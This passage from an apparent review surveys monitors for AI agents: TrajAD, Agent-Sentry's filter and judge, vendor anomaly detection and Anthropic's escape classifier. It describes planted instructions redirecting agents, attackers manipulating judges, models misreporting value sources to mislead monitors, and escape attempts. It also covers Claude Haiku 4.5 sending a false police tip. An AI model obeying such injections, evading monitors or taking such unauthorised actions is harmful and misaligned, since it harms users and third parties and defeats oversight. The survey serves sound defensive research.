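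In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to find the first wrong step in a run. They started with about 34,000 successful runs and had a language model introduce an error into each one and continue from there. Some errors made the task fail, some wasted steps, and some had the agent carry on when it should have stopped. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to classify each run and give the number of the first wrong step.

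Training raised the model's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs, from 70.4% to 81.8%. It improved error finding much more, and the model identified both the right step and what was wrong with it in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5%. The other untrained models did so in at most 9.1%. When the researchers left all household tasks out of training and tested on those, the model still detected faulty runs about as well, but it found the right step in 38% of cases instead of 53%.

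TrajAD concludes that larger models don't solve the problem, but the largest model it tests has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The errors in its data are also artificial, and the trained model may partly be detecting the style of the language model that wrote them.

Finding the step is meant to let the agent go back to just before the error and try again. The experiments don't test whether agents succeed when they retry. Undoing a step can also backfire, as it did on HotPotQA in *The Intervention Paradox*.

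### Agent-Sentry: a learned filter with a judge behind it

A fast method can decide the easy cases and leave the rest to a judge. TraceAegis does a version of this by asking a language model to check a run's contents once the order of steps looks familiar. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, built a system that sends far fewer cases to the judge. It follows where each argument of a tool call came from, which may be the user's request, a trusted tool, or an untrusted source such as an incoming email. Each call that could change something then goes through up to three checks:

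1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is part of an attack, using 17 features, such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the call if the probability is below 0.33 and blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher.
2. If the probability is in between, the system looks up sensitive values, such as account numbers, in a list from earlier harmless runs. It allows the call if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources.
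3. If the call is still undecided, a language model compares it with the user's request.

The last check is useful, for example, when an agent may email a colleague called Lily. In some tasks, the user asks for that email. In others, the user asks for something else and the agent finds a planted instruction to email her. A list of permitted addresses would either allow both emails or block both, but the judge can block the second because the user never asked for it.

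Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks, using separate runs for training and testing. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and 3.6% of the harmless runs. The judge made only 3.1% of the decisions, so the checks added an average of 0.07 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge made every decision.

Progent, an earlier system that uses written rules, blocked slightly more of the attacks (97.7%) but also blocked 30.8% of the harmless runs. Even with only 3.6% of harmless runs blocked, the shop with 10,000 refund requests a day would block about 360 harmless runs to stop 9 or 10 of its 10 harmful ones.

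With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone was nearly as good as the combination, blocking 95.4% of the attacks and 2.0% of the harmless runs. With a basic prompt, it blocked 75.5% of the attacks and 18% of the harmless runs. The main benefits of the combination are therefore speed and less dependence on one prompt. Sequeira and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers manipulated judges through the text the judges read, another reason not to rely on a judge alone.

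The learned part did badly on new tasks. When tested on the original tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark, which it had not been trained on, the system blocked 90.9% of the attacks but also 35.6% of the harmless runs. Users in those benchmarks often ask the agent to pay a bill whose details appear only in a file. The account number then comes from an untrusted source, as it would in an attack.

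The paper's abstract gives much better figures for these tasks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of harmless runs allowed. Those figures come from a version that replaces the classifier with combinations of hand-written patterns, and the researchers fitted and tested it on the same runs. On separate test runs, it allowed 87.1% of the harmless ones.

Agent-Sentry also maps more than normal behavior, since its classifier learned from labeled attacks. It relies on the agent's own language model to report where each value came from. The system checks some of these reports against the text of earlier tool results, but a manipulated or misaligned model might still mislead it. Sequeira and colleagues add that the judge can't reliably detect a fake invoice that looks exactly like a real one. The shop would have the same problem if an attacker planted a believable message with a new account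 number for the refund.

### What companies use

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service with a similar design. Statistical and small machine-learning models first look for unusual sessions in an agent's logs. A second layer examines the flagged sessions and explains its verdict, and a third looks at individual tool calls. The service runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't hold back an action such as a refund while it checks it.

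Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that Google's service was in private preview and used a language model for in-depth examination. In one example, a user asks to see an inventory 100 items at a time, but the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalog. This is unusual, although it causes no errors and breaks no explicit policy. If the learned map already contained this loop, a monitor would also have to count the repetitions to detect the problem.

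Google's first layer looks for outliers, and the second uses a language-model judge. Google is also working on letting customers add detectors written in plain language and combined with fixed rules. The overview leaves unclear whether each agent gets its own baseline, and it contains no detection or false alarm rates. Google Cloud attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each finding, but customers would need calibration data to know how many findings with a score of 0.9 are real.

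Other companies put more emphasis on baselines. Exabeam, a security vendor, says its product learns each agent's usual kinds of prompts and amounts of text, and flags departures from them. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends controlling costs by using statistical baselines to spot sudden increases in an agent's text output, tool calls or memory. Such baselines would detect a runaway loop but not a single wrongful refund.

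Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for specific behavior during tests, such as a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags such behavior, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It targets behavior already identified as dangerous, so it is closer to a written rule than to a map of normal behavior. Anthropic has published error rates for a different system, the judge in Claude Code's auto mode.

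### Could a map have caught the false police tip?

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Fortune* reported that in one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

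We can only infer whether a map would have caught this sooner. A map with one node for each tool probably would not have, because it would represent submitting a form the same way on every website. If the map distinguished between reading a page and submitting a form, and between government sites and other sites, the tip would probably have been a new transition. A monitor that checked each call before it ran could then have stopped the tip. But someone would have had to choose those distinctions in advance, and a person who thought of them could also have written a rule against submitting forms outside a list of test sites.

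A judge wouldn't have needed a list of sites, but it would have needed a description of the task's limits. If the model was instructed to complete forms it found online, a judge might have approved the tip as well. An alarm would have shortened the delay only if someone had read it promptly. If the models under test often visited new kinds of sites, a map would have raised many alarms about harmless visits, and the one about the police site could easily have waited in the queue.
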